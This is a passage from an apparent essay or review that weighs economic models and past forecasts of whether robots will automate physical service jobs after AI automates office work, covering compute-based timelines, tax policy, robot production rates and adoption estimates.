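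| Physical cost ÷ cognitive cost | g = 0.2 | g = 0.4 | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 12 | 4 |
| 36,000 | 52 | 26 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 81 | 40 | 15 |

The top row may be the most accurate for tasks that robots can already do. Physical Intelligence built most of its π0.7 robot model from a small language model, so folding a shirt doesn't seem to take millions of times more computing than writing an email. Better methods could shorten the delay further. If they cut the computing that a robot needs by 90%, and the computing that office AI needs stayed the same, the delay would shrink by 11.5 years at Bara's growth rate, or by two years if computing tripled every year.

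The biggest omission from Bara's formula is the robot itself. The formula doesn't include motors, hands or batteries, the factories to make them, or the recordings of human movement for the robot to learn from. Even with unlimited computing power, lifting a client out of bed takes a machine strong and gentle enough to do it. If that machine is the last thing missing, it is hard to predict from the growth of computing when robots will arrive.

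In this formula, physical work is automated after cognitive work, but office automation does not cause or speed up the arrival of robots. The dates for cognitive and physical automation both depend on the same growth in computing power, so the schedule would be the same even if no office ever bought AI.

Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing could replace. Workers then keep a fixed share of national income permanently, half in the example. The result depends on assuming that such tasks exist and that the economy can't grow without them, and Bara doesn't show that any real job fits that description.

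### When office workers want manual jobs

In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) ask what governments should do if AI lowers office pay so much that cognitive workers start looking for manual jobs. In their model, the best policy before that point is to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital, such as machines and buildings. After that point, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise both traditional capital and manual work. They assume that AI lowers office pay relative to manual pay and that traditional capital raises office pay relative to manual pay, so the new policy makes switching less attractive.

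They don't estimate when the reversal will come, though they suggest it could be soon. Their model also has no separate category for robots that do manual work. A real subsidy for machinery might well cover such robots, and would then make service robots cheaper just as former clerks were applying for service jobs.

Kording and Marinescu also suggest subsidising physical investment, for example in hospitality, because in their model it makes physical workers more productive. The case for the subsidy depends on whether employers invest in things that help workers do more, such as a bigger kitchen for a cook, or in robots that replace them.

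### Earlier forecasts of the order

Frey and Osborne forecast a different order in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used these labels and nine measures of dexterity, creativity and social skill to train an algorithm to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Jobs with a probability above 70% made up 47% of American employment.

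Frey and Osborne suggested treating their probabilities of automation as a rough timeline. Most transport, office and factory jobs would go early, along with many in services, sales and construction. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and on handling irregular objects. Creative and social work, such as management, teaching and the arts, would go last. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Frey (2013) added that house cleaners were unlikely to be replaced soon because they have to handle so many different objects.

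Frey and Osborne's forecasts were right about house cleaners but wrong about much creative work. They gave writers a 4% chance of automation, editors 6% and dishwashers 77%. Language models now write fluent prose and much of the world's new software, but no robot can do everything a human dishwasher does in a busy kitchen.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with what happened to 70 American occupations between 2019 and 2024:

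| Risk in Frey and Osborne's forecast | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The forecast did separate low-risk jobs from the rest. But these averages weight all occupations equally, regardless of size, and the number of fashion models, a tiny occupation in the high-risk group, rose by 131%. Excluding them, employment in the high-risk group fell by about 6% on average, the same as in the moderate group. The 70 occupations are also unrepresentative, because they come from lists of the jobs that Microsoft's AI assistant could help with most and least.

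Employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and 47% for switchboard operators, as Frey and Osborne would have expected. It also fell by 8% for dishwashers and for the category of cleaners that includes hotel maids, but pay rose by 36% for dishwashers and 35% for the cleaners. If robots had been replacing these workers, employers would have had less reason to raise pay so much. A shortage of workers after the pandemic better explains both changes.

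Machine-learning researchers made a similar mistake about order in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them. The typical respondent expected AI to outperform people at folding laundry by about 2022, writing school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027 and working in retail by 2031. AI reached the essay milestone years early, but the laundry milestone is already late, since robots that fold well still take several times as long as a person. The researchers knew of Moravec's paradox and still underestimated how hard it would be for a machine to handle cloth.

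In its 2018 report *Will robots really steal our jobs?*, the consultancy PwC predicted three waves of automation. Algorithms would take over simple calculations and data analysis by the early 2020s. Clerical support would be automated by the late 2020s, when robots would also work in controlled places such as warehouses. Driving and manual work in changeable surroundings would be automated by the mid-2030s. PwC estimated that about 3% of jobs could be at risk in the first wave, rising to 20% in the second and 30% in the third.

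PwC's predicted order has been the most accurate of the three so far, although driverless taxis were carrying passengers in Phoenix long before the mid-2030s and office AI can already do far more than clerical support. It is too early to check the forecast for manual work. All three forecasts treated the automation of driving as a single event, but Waymo took years to expand from its first city to its fifteenth.

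### What machines could do and what employers will buy

Oxford Economics estimates that robots and other automation have the technical potential to replace a fifth of American jobs. Its economists assessed whether technology already on sale could do most or all of the work in more than 800 occupations. In transport and logistics, the share of jobs that could be replaced is about 60%, according to CBS News' *20% of U.S. jobs are highly vulnerable to robots and automation*. Hotels and catering also rank high, because kiosks can check guests in and robots could take over some housekeeping.

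Nico Palesch, who wrote the report, told CBS News that the potential to automate these jobs does not mean they will all go "this year, next year or even within five years". Palesch expects restaurants to hire fewer cashiers as kiosks spread, and expects some to open new branches and move cashiers into the kitchen. The firm is also cautious about office AI, finding in January 2026 that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports.

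McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025) counts working hours instead of jobs. It estimates that existing technology could in theory do the tasks that fill 57% of American working hours, with software agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. If a robot could do a hotel cleaner's vacuuming but not most of the job, McKinsey's total would include the hours spent vacuuming, while Oxford Economics' would leave the job out.

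Estimates of adoption can be much lower than these estimates of potential. Suppose robots could do 13 of every 100 hours of work, but would save money in only a third of workplaces, and half of those employers bought them within ten years. Robots would then do about two hours in every 100. A forecast of potential and a forecast of adoption may therefore differ by a factor of six even if they agree on what robots can do.

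The economist Bryan Seegmiller and colleagues try to estimate demand for workers directly. Their 2025 paper *Technology and Labor Markets* finds that new technology mostly favoured better-educated and better-paid occupations during the twentieth century. Their model predicts that AI will instead favour occupations that pay less, need less education and employ more men. That would support the claim that office work is automated before physical service work in the medium term, but the projection covers only AI, not a later wave of robots.

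Another paper by Seegmiller's group, cited by Kording and Marinescu, finds that AI reduces demand for workers in exposed jobs but raises demand for workers overall, because the firms that use it grow. Firms that don't use AI grow less, so food preparation and serving have lost some of their share of employment, which complicates the idea that workers will move into physical services. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline model, wages can fall only if the physical sector's share of workers rises, so by that test office automation should still be raising wages.

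### Could automated research speed up robot production?

The strongest argument for the causal claim is Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). It depends on AI automating research, engineering and management, and hardly at all on AI replacing clerical workers such as payroll clerks.

In one forecast, physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years while AI directs human workers. Much of that output goes into robots and the factories that make them. Once robots can do the factory work too, their number doubles about once a year. Later, much smaller machines might copy themselves even faster.

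How soon humanoid robots could match the number of human workers depends heavily on how quickly their number doubles. Manufacturers shipped about 43,500 humanoids between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026, based on IDC's figures. Matching the 4.68 million care aides in the United States would take almost seven doublings. That would take about seven years if the number doubled annually, but about 40 years if it doubled every six years, as the number of robots worldwide most recently did. Humanoid shipments are already more than doubling each year, but they started from a tiny base, and the factories still depend on people.

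In Kording and Marinescu's baseline model, once AI does every intelligence task, even an infinite amount of further AI would only roughly triple output, because physical output is fixed. Davidson and Hadshar would reply that robots would increase physical output. The disagreement is over whether AI can expand factories, mines and power supplies quickly, and Kording and Marinescu assume an answer in their equations instead of testing it. Korinek and Suh show that even with full automation, growth could stall and wages could collapse if minerals or other fixed resources run short.

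Research also tends to get harder. Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year, so the amount of research would have to double every seven or eight years to keep progress steady. People have struggled to sustain that growth, but AI systems that do research might manage it, because a company with more computing power can run more copies of them. Falling productivity is therefore a reason to expect slower progress than the number of these systems would suggest, but not to expect progress to stop.

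Restrepo's model includes automated science and still produces no explosion. If β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, output eventually grows at this rate:

growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

If computing grows at 20% a year and β equals 2, output grows at a constant 30% a year, which is very fast. Output growth would accelerate only if the growth of computing did, and Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. In Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, robots could also build chip factories, which might make computing grow faster.

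Some robot testing takes time however skilled the engineers are. A company has to run a robot for months to learn which joints wear out, and a care home will want to see it lift many volunteers before it lifts a frail resident. Simulations can replace some of this testing, as they have for driverless cars, but Waymo's cars still had problems at real construction zones.

Even if robots are produced very quickly, they might not enter service jobs early. While robots are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn the most, which in Davidson and Hadshar's scenario means mines, chip plants and the factories that build more robots. Hotels and care homes would have to bid against those buyers, and could still be hiring former clerks after the number of robots has doubled several times.
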